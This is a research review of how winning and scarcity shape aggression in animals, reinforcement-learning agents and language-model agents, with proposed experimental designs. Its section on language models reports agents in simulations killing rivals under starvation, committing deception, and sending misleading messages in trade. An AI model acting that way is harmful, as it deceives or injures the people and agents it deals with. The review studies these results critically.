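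The high starting chance of attack may help explain why loser effects are stronger than winner effects in these models. An individual that already attacks 99% of the time can hardly become more likely to attack. A past win can still help it persist, because a higher preference takes more penalties to wear down. In the staged test, top-ranked individuals fought hard and took more damage than the others.

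In these models, learning produces a winner effect only if the generalisation factor is above 0. Otherwise, no number of wins would change an individual's preference for attacking a stranger. Raising the factor to 0.5 in one case strengthened both the winner and loser effects. According to *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, very strong effects in Leimar's 2021 model can slow or prevent the formation of a hierarchy, especially in large groups. This suggests one reason for selection to keep generalisation low.

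The same generalisation factor governs learning from wins and from losses, so selection that favours a loser effect in weak individuals will also produce a winner effect in strong ones. Part of the winner effect may therefore be a by-product of selection for the loser effect. Perkes and Laskowski's simulated animals need no such factor, because they estimate their own size and can use that estimate against every opponent.

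### Hierarchies among ordinary reinforcement learners

Artificial agents do not usually get their learning traits from a history of fighting. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents in a game with no built-in ranks or differences in strength. In each episode, the agents played one round of Chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove game, in random pairs. An agent that attacked a yielding opponent received 5, and the opponent received −2. Each agent received 0 if both yielded and −10 if both attacked.

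Each agent could see only its opponent's identity number. Each had its own neural network and learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The agents updated their policies every 512 episodes and trained only with their own group.

Rachum and colleagues measured an agent's aggressiveness by how often it attacked. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its attack rate in their shared contests was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's. Across 300 separately trained populations, the agents formed 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Within a population, the hierarchy was stable, but in preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

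The ranks seem to have been arbitrary. Six agents can form 720 different hierarchies without cycles. If each hierarchy with a cycle appeared only once, the 283 populations without cycles produced 231 different hierarchies. Choosing at random from the 720 hierarchies 283 times would give about 234 different ones.

Much of what the agents learned concerned particular opponents. Rachum and colleagues replaced some of the identity numbers with random ones and trained ten populations at each of eleven levels of accuracy. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the smaller the difference in aggressiveness within each pair. This would not have happened if the agents had relied entirely on one value shared across all opponents.

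The researchers did not test how a high-ranked agent treats a stranger. In the closest experiment, they moved up to four trained agents into a group with untrained newcomers. Each newcomer took the identity number of an agent from the old population, so the experienced agents could not tell that it was new. When two experienced agents joined four newcomers, a median of 80% of the dominance relations among the newcomers matched those in the old population, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

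This result is indirect evidence of generalisation. A newcomer could observe only its opponents' numbers and its own rewards, so the old order could affect how two newcomers treated each other only if what they had learned from the experienced agents carried over. Some carry-over is likely in a neural network, because it uses many of the same connections to choose its action against every opponent. A test for a winner effect would give randomly chosen agents a series of wins, then match them with an opponent whose number they had never seen.

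A stable hierarchy alone is not evidence of a winner effect. Hierarchies also emerge in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022), but the modellers built in the rule that winning makes an agent more likely to win again. Rachum and colleagues' agents had no such rule and relied heavily on recognising one another.

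### When the opponent learns too

The agents settled into ranks because their opponents were learning as well. Consider just two players with the payoffs that Rachum and colleagues used. If the rival attacks with probability $q$, attacking returns $5(1-q)-10q$ on average and yielding returns $-2q$. The advantage of attacking is therefore

$$5 - 13q$$

Attacking brings more reward than yielding if the rival attacks less than about 38% of the time, and less reward if the rival attacks more often. This threshold would move if the rewards changed, for instance because food became scarce.

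Suppose Player 1 starts by attacking 40% of the time and Player 2 starts at 37%. Both use the actor's rule with a learning rate of 0.1 and update after every five contests. The table shows their average behaviour, without the random variation of individual contests.

| Contests | Player 1 attacks | Player 1's advantage from attacking | Player 2 attacks | Player 2's advantage from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
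| 0 | 40% | 0.19 | 37% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 43% | 0.56 | 34% | −0.60 |
| 20 | 52% | 1.54 | 27% | −1.80 |
| 30 | 74% | 3.24 | 14% | −4.60 |
| 40 | 90% | 4.29 | 5% | −6.69 |
| 50 | 95% | 4.60 | 3% | −7.30 |

At first, Player 2 yields only three percentage points more often than Player 1. This gives Player 1 slightly more reward for attacking, so it attacks more. Attacking then becomes less rewarding for Player 2, which yields even more often. After 50 contests their roles are nearly fixed, although neither player is stronger.

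If both players started by attacking 50% of the time, attacking would return 1.5 less than yielding for each of them, so both would attack less at first. As their attack rates approached 38%, a few lucky results could lead one player to settle into attacking and the other into yielding. This would explain why Rachum and colleagues' populations, trained under the same rules, ended up with different hierarchies.

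Over the first 30 contests, Player 1's chance of attacking rises faster and faster, from about 1 percentage point per five contests to about 12. The increases then shrink because the rival has almost stopped attacking and Player 1 has little room left to change. An opponent's learning can therefore make aggression grow faster for a while, even though the learning rule stays the same.

This feedback produces a winner effect only if Player 1's learning generalises across opponents. Suppose Player 1 now meets a stranger that attacks 37% of the time. If Player 1 keeps separate values for each opponent, it attacks the stranger 40% of the time, as it did at the start, and it attacks while the stranger yields in 25% of contests. If it uses one shared value for all opponents, it attacks 95% of the time, and it attacks while the stranger yields in 60% of contests.

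The extra wins bring little extra reward, however, because both players attack in about a third of the contests against this stranger. The average reward is −0.55 for attacking and −0.74 for yielding. If the stranger also attacks 95% of the time, the rewards are −9.25 for attacking and −1.9 for yielding. An agent that carries its aggression over to strangers may therefore lose a lot of reward, and with further learning it should come to distinguish between opponents if it can.

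Agents that cannot tell their opponents apart can still take up different roles. In a group of six, two could always attack and four could always yield. Each attacker would then face another attacker in 20% of its contests, and each yielder would face one in 40%, so none would gain by switching. Such attackers would also attack strangers.

Testing a winner against a fresh opponent does not entirely remove this feedback, because the new opponent may learn during the test. Leimar and Bshary's simulated individuals update their preferences after every round, so a small carry-over from earlier wins could grow into a decisive advantage within one contest.

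### Wins on home ground

An agent's learning can also be specific to a place. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes an early theoretical result in which a territory's owner and an intruder settle a contest without fighting because one role wins by convention. Two learners in the hawk-dove game could reach such a convention if they kept separate values for being at home and being away. They might then attack strangers at home and yield to them elsewhere.

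Rieger, Fuxjager and colleagues report in *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Plasticity in the Form of Winner and Loser Effects* that male California mice develop the full winner effect only if they win in their home cage. Mice that had won in an unfamiliar cage showed no more fighting ability than inexperienced residents.

One possible explanation is that the mice learned to attack in a particular place. A win in an unfamiliar cage would then make a mouse more likely to attack there, but not in its home cage. Premise 4 would fail in new places even if it held with new opponents.

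Alternatively, the mice may learn less from a win away from home. Driving an intruder out of a territory may be more rewarding than beating a stranger in a bare cage, and so produce a larger prediction error. A testosterone pulse after a win may also strengthen learning, and Rieger and colleagues report that the pulse occurs only after wins at home. In white-footed mice, which normally have neither the pulse nor the winner effect, injecting testosterone after wins produced a winner effect.

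Changes in the brain fit this alternative better. After wins at home, but not after wins in an unfamiliar cage, the number of androgen receptors, through which testosterone acts, rose in two reward regions, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area. In the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region linked to aggression, the number rose after wins in either place, so the mice's brains also responded to wins away from home.

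The receptor counts do not show what the mice learned, so behaviour is the better test. An experimenter could let mice win repeatedly in one unfamiliar cage, then test some of them against strangers in that cage and others at home. If the learning is tied to place, the mice should do better than inexperienced mice in the cage where they won, but not at home. If mice learn less from winning away from home, they should show little or no winner effect in either place.

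## Scarcity, success and aggression in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Artificial agents can learn to attack each other in a game that never rewards an attack directly. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned to collect apples and could shoot each other out of the way. The agents shot more when apples were scarce. Shooting led to apples and became more common, which looks like the process in the five premises. But an agent can learn that attacking leads to reward without showing a winner effect, and the experiment did not separate the two.

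### The Gathering game

The game, called Gathering, takes place on a grid seen from above. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed time after a player picks it. A player can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. Neither player gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only reason to shoot is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

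Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning to estimate the value of each action from an image of the nearby grid. Both players learned at the same time, and each treated the other as part of the environment. At every step, a player moved in one of four directions, turned left or right, fired or stood still. It chose some actions at random, a share that fell from 100% to 10% during training, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and training lasted 40 million steps.

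Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game. They varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or removed players stayed out for a long time, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

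The measure may exaggerate the effect of removal time. If it includes shots fired while the rival was out, an agent's measured rate rises the longer its rival is out, even if its behaviour stays the same. Late in training, random actions alone would make an agent fire on about 1.25% of steps. If its rival were out half the time, the measured rate would be about 2.5%.

A shot gains credit because the agent can expect more apples once the rival is gone. Premise 1 therefore holds in Gathering only because winning brings more apples, and only when the rival was taking apples the agent could have picked itself.

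### Why scarcity makes removal pay

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentive. Suppose two agents share the apples equally, and each can pick at most 0.2 apples per step because it has to walk between them. To remove its rival, an agent spends ten steps aiming, during which it picks nothing. The rival then stays out for 50 steps.

| Apples grown per step | Picked per step with rival | Picked per step alone | Gain over 50 steps alone | Cost of aiming | Net gain |
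|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

When 0.5 apples grow per step, both agents already pick as fast as they can, so an agent that removes its rival gains nothing and wastes the time it spent aiming. When only 0.1 grow per step, the agent could have had any apple its rival picks, so removing the rival leaves more for the agent.

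The benefit of shooting also depends on how long the rival is removed. If the rival stayed out for only ten steps in the scarcest case, the agent would gain 0.5 apples and lose 0.5 while aiming, so shooting would bring no net gain. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", which is confusing because it harms only the removed player and benefits the shooter. A higher "conflict-cost" therefore makes attacking more attractive, although it also makes being the victim worse.

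To test whether aggression increased reward, Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents, trained in harsh conditions, and peaceful agents, trained in mild ones, against each other. Where the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which an aggressive agent gets more reward than a peaceful one against either kind of opponent, but two peaceful agents get more than two aggressive ones. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

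This gives some support to the first half of premise 5, that more aggression brings more wins, although the researchers counted apples rather than wins. The aggressive and peaceful agents had trained under different conditions, so comparing them does not show how winning affected the agents.

### Patience, stored experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied how much the agents discounted future reward. Agents that discounted it less were more aggressive, probably because aiming takes time away from collecting apples and the extra apples come later. In the scarcest case in the table, the net gain from shooting is 2 apples without discounting, about 1.3 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and about −0.15 with a factor of 0.9, so a very impatient agent would do better not to shoot. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

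Agents that trained on a larger store of recent experience were less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together, cooperating was the harder skill, and larger networks made the wolves hunt alone less often. Larger networks therefore seem to help agents learn the more complex behaviour, whether or not it is aggressive.

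Shooting takes skill, so an agent that has won many times may win again because it aims better, even if it is no more willing to fight. A test for success-reinforced aggression has to measure accuracy and willingness to fight separately.

### Why Gathering does not show a winner effect

Leibo and colleagues showed that agents learn to attack where attacking increases their reward. They varied scarcity and removal time but not an agent's record of wins, so their results don't show that one win makes the next more likely.

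Rising aggression during training does not show this either. If two equally skilled agents both learn to shoot more, each still wins about half of their contests. Losing might contribute to the rise, since an agent that has been shot many times could learn to shoot first.

The agents also trained with a single partner, and nobody measured how a successful agent treated a new opponent. The game's design would probably have made it easy for aggression to carry over to new opponents, because every rival appears as the same red square and an agent can recognise a new one only by its behaviour. Gathering therefore comes close to the case where all rivals share one value, and premise 4 would be partly built in.

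A single win would probably have little effect on these agents. By default, each one trained on random samples from its last 100,000 steps (100 episodes), and the few steps that led to one removal would be a tiny fraction of those 100,000. Lehner and colleagues' rats did well against strangers after one staged win, but a deep Q-network might need hundreds of wins.

### A test with randomised wins

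In animal experiments, researchers most often stage wins and losses, according to *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025). Artificial agents allow a better controlled version of this design because an experimenter can copy them exactly.

1. Train many agents separately under moderate scarcity, and stop when they shoot at some opportunities but not all. An agent that already shoots at every opportunity has no room to become more aggressive.
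2. Make four copies of each agent and randomly assign each copy to one of the early experiences in the table below.
3. Let the copies learn from a set number of contests against scripted rivals. The rivals follow the same script in every group, and the program decides whose hits count.
4. Stop all learning and match each copy with strangers of equal skill. Keep apple growth, removal time and the share of random actions the same for every group.
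5. Record how often each copy shoots when a rival is within range, how soon it first shoots, how often it hits, and how often it removes the stranger before the stranger removes it.

| Group | Early experience |
|---|---|
| Winners | The agent's hits count and the rival's do not |
| Losers | The rival's hits count and the agent's do not |
| Unearned absence | No hits count, but the rival disappears as often and for as long as the winners' rivals do, at times unrelated to the agent's shots |
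| No result | No hits count and the rival stays |

The winners show a winner effect if they beat strangers more often than the no-result group does. If they shoot more but do not win more, the first half of premise 5 has failed. If they hit more often but are no quicker to shoot, they have gained skill rather than aggression.

The unearned-absence group controls for the extra time winners get alone with the apples. If this group became as aggressive as the winners, credit for shooting could not explain the increase in aggression. But if only the winners became more aggressive, the connection between their shots and the rival's removal must have contributed.

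The last two steps require fixed payoffs. If winners faced scarcer apples than the other groups, or rivals that were easier to hit, they might shoot more simply because shooting earned more reward. Turning learning off during the test also prevents a small initial difference from growing as the two opponents adapt to each other.

To test for compounding, the experimenter could measure aggression in a frozen copy after 10, 20, 30 and 40 early wins. If aggression compounds, it would have to rise more between 20 and 30 wins than between 10 and 20. Giving each rival its own colour would test premise 4, because the agents could then learn to attack only the rivals they had beaten.

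### Tagging in a shared orchard

Agents can also create the scarcity that makes aggression advantageous. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained groups of deep Q-networks in an orchard where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of regrowth at each step. The chance is 1% with one or two apples nearby and zero with none. One hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps, and again no agent receives a reward for the hit.

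The agents went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful. The agents learned to find them and used the beam less and less, since it brought them no benefit. Some of this decline may have come from the training schedule, because the agents also took fewer random actions over time.

By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard. At the worst point, they left nothing to regrow by about halfway through an episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

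From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to remove one another when apples were very scarce, and then began to do so when apples were more plentiful too. As conflict increased, the harvest rose again and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, because fewer agents were picking at once and the trees had time to recover. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

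The spread of tagging from scarce to more plentiful conditions could be success-reinforced aggression. Agents benefited from tagging in a bare orchard and may have carried the habit over to fuller ones. But they also had a good reason to tag earlier, since removing a rival while many apples remain protects future growth. The experiments did not separate these explanations. One test would be to place the trained agents in an orchard where apples regrow quickly whatever happens, so that tagging has no benefit, and see whether they still tag at first.

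In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, kept up the supply of apples there and collected more than they did. The other agents generally used up the apples on the rest of the map. The agent with the beam learned from successful attacks, but its success depended on an ability that no other agent had.

Perolat and colleagues came closest to following an agent's record of success in an experiment where every agent had a beam again and the map had walls. They identified the agent that collected the most apples in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its later rewards. Its advantage eventually disappeared on a map of four equal regions with one entrance each, but lasted when one region had denser apples. Early success brought no lasting advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

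If winning alone made agents more aggressive and more successful, we might expect an early leader to keep its lead on more of these maps. The pattern suggests that a rich, defensible territory mattered more. However, the researchers tracked apples rather than aggression, and they selected the leader after the fact. It may have learned faster than the others or been lucky, and it kept facing the same group. The stable hierarchies of Rachum and colleagues don't isolate the effect of winning either, because nobody assigned wins at random in that study or this one.

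### Language models under scarcity

Recent experiments often replace small networks trained from scratch with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These models have already learned a great deal about fighting and sharing from human writing, so a language model that attacks a rival may not have learned to do so from winning.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs that controlled ten agents in a version of Gathering. The language models themselves did not change, but they revised their programs three times, using the results of each round of games. When given only the average reward per agent, they wrote programs with elaborate combat routines. When also given measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked.

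In Gathering, the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same total reward per step (3.47 and 3.53 for Claude, 4.58 and 4.59 for Gemini). The agents did not learn from their wins, because their programs stayed fixed during play. The language model could not learn from an individual agent's wins either, because all ten agents ran the same program and the model received only their average reward. If one agent gained apples by removing another, the victim's loss pulled the average back down. The combat routines therefore probably came from what the model had learned about such games in its earlier training.

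Some language models attack readily when they are about to starve. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side in a simulated world without food. Each had 20 units of energy and lost at least one per step. An agent could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked.

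The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. None of the two-agent trials had plentiful food, so they do not show how much scarcity contributed. The agents also could not have learned much from winning, because they were not trained on the outcomes, their memory covered only three steps, and a successful attack left no one else to attack.

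In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a robot controlled by a language model with two simulated humans and a limited supply of food. DeepSeek-R1 committed an average of 4.3 ethical violations per run, such as deception, while GPT-4o committed none. There were only three runs per setting. The robots died with 8 to 12 of their original 15 units of food uneaten, so their behaviour may owe as much to poor planning as to competition. The agents remembered earlier events within a run, but the researchers did not train them on outcomes or compare winners with losers.

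Attack counts can also mislead when agents die. In Pasichnyk (2026), *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to consume food every turn to stay alive. Two games that required 2 units of food per turn had 76 and 85 attacks, while the harshest game, which required 7, had only 19. But agents in the harshest game died so quickly that they took only 201 actions in total, compared with 648 when the requirement was 2. Attacks made up about 9% of actions in the harshest game and about 12% to 13% in the other two, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts. Most settings had a single game, so even this difference may be due to chance. Agents carried nothing over from one game to the next, and Pasichnyk did not test whether a successful attack led to more attacks within a game.

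Other recent experiments measure conduct that is further from fighting:

- In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a fishery could vote on rules and exile members of their group. How readily they sacrificed others depended on scarcity and on one sentence in their instructions, and existing savings could make them much less willing to exile anyone.
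- *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents had 58% higher odds of sending misleading or otherwise misaligned messages when their stock was low. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, when other language models judged the messages.
- *The Energy Society* (2026) describes an experiment that halved the number of available jobs. Some agents did better as a result, taking on more of the hard jobs and completing more of them.

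None of these results shows an effect of earlier wins. The finding on savings suggests that wealth could mask such an effect, because a winner often ends up richer and a richer agent may have less need to attack. A winner-effect test should therefore give all agents equal resources before they meet the stranger.

### Agents that carry lessons forward

Language-model agents can learn from experience by keeping notes, without any change to the model. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five agents play the same orchard game five times. Apples grew back only near other apples. An agent could zap a rival to remove it from play for 12 steps, but earned no points for doing so. After each game, every agent wrote a short list of lessons for the next one.

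Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 copies kept their orchards alive much longer than teams of other models, because they left apples to regrow. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile, and one wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it also gave up restraint, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the other models' teams.

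These agents clearly learned from outcomes, but they learned about harvesting rather than zapping, and they learned from losing apples to rivals rather than from beating them. The set-up would still suit a winner-effect test. An experimenter could randomly make an agent's zaps succeed or fail in the first four trials, introduce unfamiliar rivals in the fifth, and count how often the agent zapped them.

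In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. Each model learned from its own payoff minus the average payoff in comparable games, a baseline of the kind discussed earlier. All the models started out inclined to cooperate but became greedy. Agents trained this way could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a more advanced model that cooperated too readily.

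Here the agents did learn from their successes. But greed was rewarded in these games, and the researchers did not assign early successes at random, so the result has the same limitation as the one from Gathering. It also concerns taking more than a fair share, which is not an attack.

The behavior that such training strengthens depends on the reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that agents trained on hidden-role games learned to sway other players' decisions when they were explicitly rewarded for that influence. An agent rewarded for winning an argument could therefore learn persuasion instead of aggression.

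Designers can even reverse the link between success and greed. Piche and colleagues also trained models with a method called Advantage Alignment. It uses each player's advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. If $A_t$ is the agent's own advantage at step $t$ and $B_t$ is its partner's, the method strengthens the agent's action in proportion to

$$A_t + \kappa\,B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k$$

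where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and the sum measures how well the agent has done recently. Suppose that a greedy move gives the agent an advantage of 0.5 and its partner −1, and that $\kappa$ is 1. Ordinary training would strengthen the move by 0.5 whatever had happened before. With Advantage Alignment, if the recent sum is 1, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat the move. If the sum is −1, the total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and greed grows stronger.

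Models trained this way earned more together than the greedy models did, and still punished greedy partners. This result rules out the broad claim that any agent trained on reward will become greedier when it succeeds. It does not refute the narrower claim that agents which learn only from their own prediction errors must show a winner effect, because the method also needs the partner's rewards during training.

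## Learning biases that could make repeated wins compound

In the textbook actor-critic learner, a winning streak eventually stops making the agent more aggressive, because the agent comes to expect its wins. Human brains may not follow these rules exactly. Researchers have reported that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, that a good mood makes later rewards feel larger, and that separate brain pathways learn the benefits and costs of an action. A successful agent may also stop trying alternatives. Any of these could keep aggression growing after it would have levelled off in the textbook learner.

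Most of the evidence for these biases comes from gambling tasks, in which people choose between symbols or slot machines for small sums of money. The experiments did not measure aggression, so applying their findings to fights is an extrapolation.

### Learning more from good surprises

Suppose a learner corrects its estimate by 0.3 of each positive prediction error but only 0.1 of each negative one. It wins half its contests, and wins are worth 1 and losses 0, so the true value of a contest is 0.5. If its estimate starts at 0.5, a win raises it by 0.15 and a loss lowers it by only 0.05, so the estimate climbs. As it climbs, wins become less surprising and losses more so. At 0.75, a win adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss removes 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the estimate stays around there. In general, if $p$ is the chance of winning, it settles around

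$$V^* = \frac{p\,\alpha_+}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}$$

where $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ are the learning rates for good and bad surprises. This can never exceed 1, the worth of a win. The result is inflated but stable.

The inflated estimate can still lead to more fighting. If yielding always brings 0.6, it brings a higher average reward than attacking, but this learner values attacking at 0.75 and so prefers to attack. It is also slow to give up. If its rivals become too strong to beat, five straight losses lower its estimate from 0.75 to 0.44, while an unbiased learner with a rate of 0.2 would drop from 0.5 to 0.16.

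However, the gains from a winning streak do not compound. Starting from 0.5, three wins in a row raise the estimate by 0.15, 0.105 and 0.074. The increases shrink quickly because the high learning rate for wins moves the learner's expectations toward the actual reward faster.

In an actor-critic learner, the outcome depends on which part has the bias. If both parts use a learning rate of 0.3 after wins and 0.1 after losses, the critic's estimate settles at 0.75 and the actor's gains and losses cancel. If only the actor is biased and the critic is accurate, an agent that attacks every time adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to its preference for attack after a win and subtracts 0.05 after a loss, an average gain of 0.05 per contest. Without the softmax factor, the preference rises by 5 over 100 contests, enough to take the chance of attack from 50% to 99%. The softmax factor slows this growth but does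 not set a ceiling. An agent that wins only half its fights therefore still develops a runaway preference for attack, although the growth does not compound, because the steps never get larger.

The main evidence for unequal learning rates comes from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017). Two groups of 20 adults repeatedly chose between two symbols that paid out with different probabilities, and the researchers estimated each person's learning rates from these choices. The first group saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. The second group also saw what the other symbol would have paid. They showed the same bias for the chosen symbol, but learned more from bad surprises than from good ones for the other symbol. Both groups gave more weight to results that supported their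 choices.

Palminteri and colleagues measured the bias in the first group as the difference between the two learning rates divided by their sum. It averaged 0.76 in the more biased half and 0.11 in the less biased half. For an even contest truly worth 0.5, the formula above then gives average values of 0.88 and 0.56. People with a stronger bias were more likely to settle on a favourite when both symbols paid out equally often. The model has no separate actor, so the experiment cannot show whether people have the kind of bias that would make a preference keep growing.

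### Whether the bias is real

An unbiased learner can look biased if its learning rate falls over time. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated people who learned by Bayes' rule, which in this task weights good and bad surprises equally but gives less weight to each new result. The learning rate starts at 1/3, then falls to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. When Godara fitted a model with constant learning rates to these simulated choices, the fit showed the same biases that Palminteri and colleagues had reported. Biased learners and learners whose learning rate falls both switch less often between options, so a falling rate shows up as bias in the fitted model.

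Godara then reanalysed the data from Palminteri and colleagues' second group. The Bayesian model described most participants best after a penalty for complexity. The biased models fitted the choices more closely on average but had more adjustable parameters, so the result depends on how heavily the comparison penalises extra parameters. Godara suggests that people may combine some bias with learning that slows over time, but does not conclude that they are Bayesian.

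The distinction matters for premise 5. During a winning streak, a Bayesian learner's estimate rises by the same shrinking steps as the chance of attack in Roth–Erev learning. In the long run, the estimate converges to the true value rather than a higher one.

*Learning From Success or Failure?* reports a similar problem. Its model showed a clear bias towards good surprises when its learning rates were constant, but none when they could change over time. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports that researchers disagree even about the direction of the bias.

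Other recent evidence is harder to explain as learning slowing down. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people received feedback from sources that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They gave positive feedback more weight than negative feedback from all three sources, and the difference was relatively larger when the source was unreliable. The experiment's Bayesian models predicted the opposite bias. The asymmetry also appears outside gambling. In the foraging task in *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging*, people revised their estimate of the available reward upwards more readily than downwards.

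Godara proposes a test in which people first learn about an option that pays half the time, then learn separately about a new one that pays slightly more, and finally choose between the two. Someone who overestimates the old option will stick with it. The test would also work for contests. People who had won half their fights against one kind of opponent could choose between another such fight and a safe payment slightly above the fight's true worth. A taste for risk or for fighting would also make them choose the fight, so the experimenter would have to measure both beforehand.

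Repetition alone could also look like biased learning. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* identifies a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum in mice that strengthens repeated responses to a sound regardless of their value. If attacks work the same way, an animal that attacks often could form a habit of attacking whether it wins or loses, and its aggression would be self-reinforcing without being reinforced by success.

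### Mood as momentum

A good surprise can lift a person's mood, and a good mood can make the next reward feel larger. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as a running measure of whether recent rewards have been better or worse than expected. If winning lifts mood in this way, each win could make the next one feel more rewarding.

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, added this feedback to an ordinary value learner. As *Navigating Uncertainty* writes out the rule, a reward $r$ feels like

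$$r_{\text{felt}} = r\,f^{\,m}$$

where $m$ is mood, from −1 to 1, and $f$ is the strength of the bias. Mood follows a running average of recent prediction errors. If $f$ is 1, mood has no effect on felt reward. If $f$ is 2, a reward of 10 feels like 20 in the best possible mood and 5 in the worst. The learner then computes its prediction error from the felt reward.

The table below shows the prediction errors during a winning streak. It uses the settings from Eldar and Niv's simulations, with a reward of 10 each time, update rates of 0.1, and value and mood both starting at 0.

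| Win | No mood bias ($f$ = 1) | Mild bias ($f$ = 1.2) | Strong bias ($f$ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 9 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| 3rd | 8.1 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| 4th | 7.3 | 8.9 | 15.7 |
| 5th | 6.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 |

With the mild bias, the second win produces a larger error than the first, and with the strong bias, the errors grow until the third win. If these errors train an actor, each of these early wins can increase its preference for attack by more than the last, so the effect of winning can compound. But the errors grow for only a few wins, because mood has a maximum and the learned value keeps moving closer to the felt reward.

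The learned value then oscillates instead of levelling off. It rises above 10 while the agent is in a good mood. As the surprises fade, the mood returns to normal and the same reward of 10 becomes disappointing. This lowers the mood further, and the learned value falls until the same reward is a good surprise again. In Eldar and Niv's simulation with $f$ = 1.2, value and mood were still oscillating when the run ended after 500 identical rewards. The learned value can never exceed $r \times f$, which is 12 here. An agent with this bias could win every fight and still have periods when winning made it less inclined to attack.

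To test the idea in people, Eldar and Niv had 56 participants learn which slot machines paid 25 cents most often. Half of the participants then won $7 in a rigged wheel-of-fortune draw, and the other half lost $7. Everyone then played a new set of machines, and later chose between old and new machines that paid out equally often. If mood changes how rewarding a payout feels, winners should prefer the machines they played after the draw, and losers should prefer the ones they played before it.

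Only participants who scored high on a questionnaire about hypomanic traits, which measures a tendency towards unstable moods, showed this preference. The pattern appeared both in the 30 people who did only the behavioural task and in the 26 who did it in a brain scanner, but it was at the edge of statistical significance in each group. In the scanner, the striatum of high scorers responded more strongly to small rewards after a win on the wheel and less strongly after a loss. The wheel's effect on mood was no longer significant by the third game.

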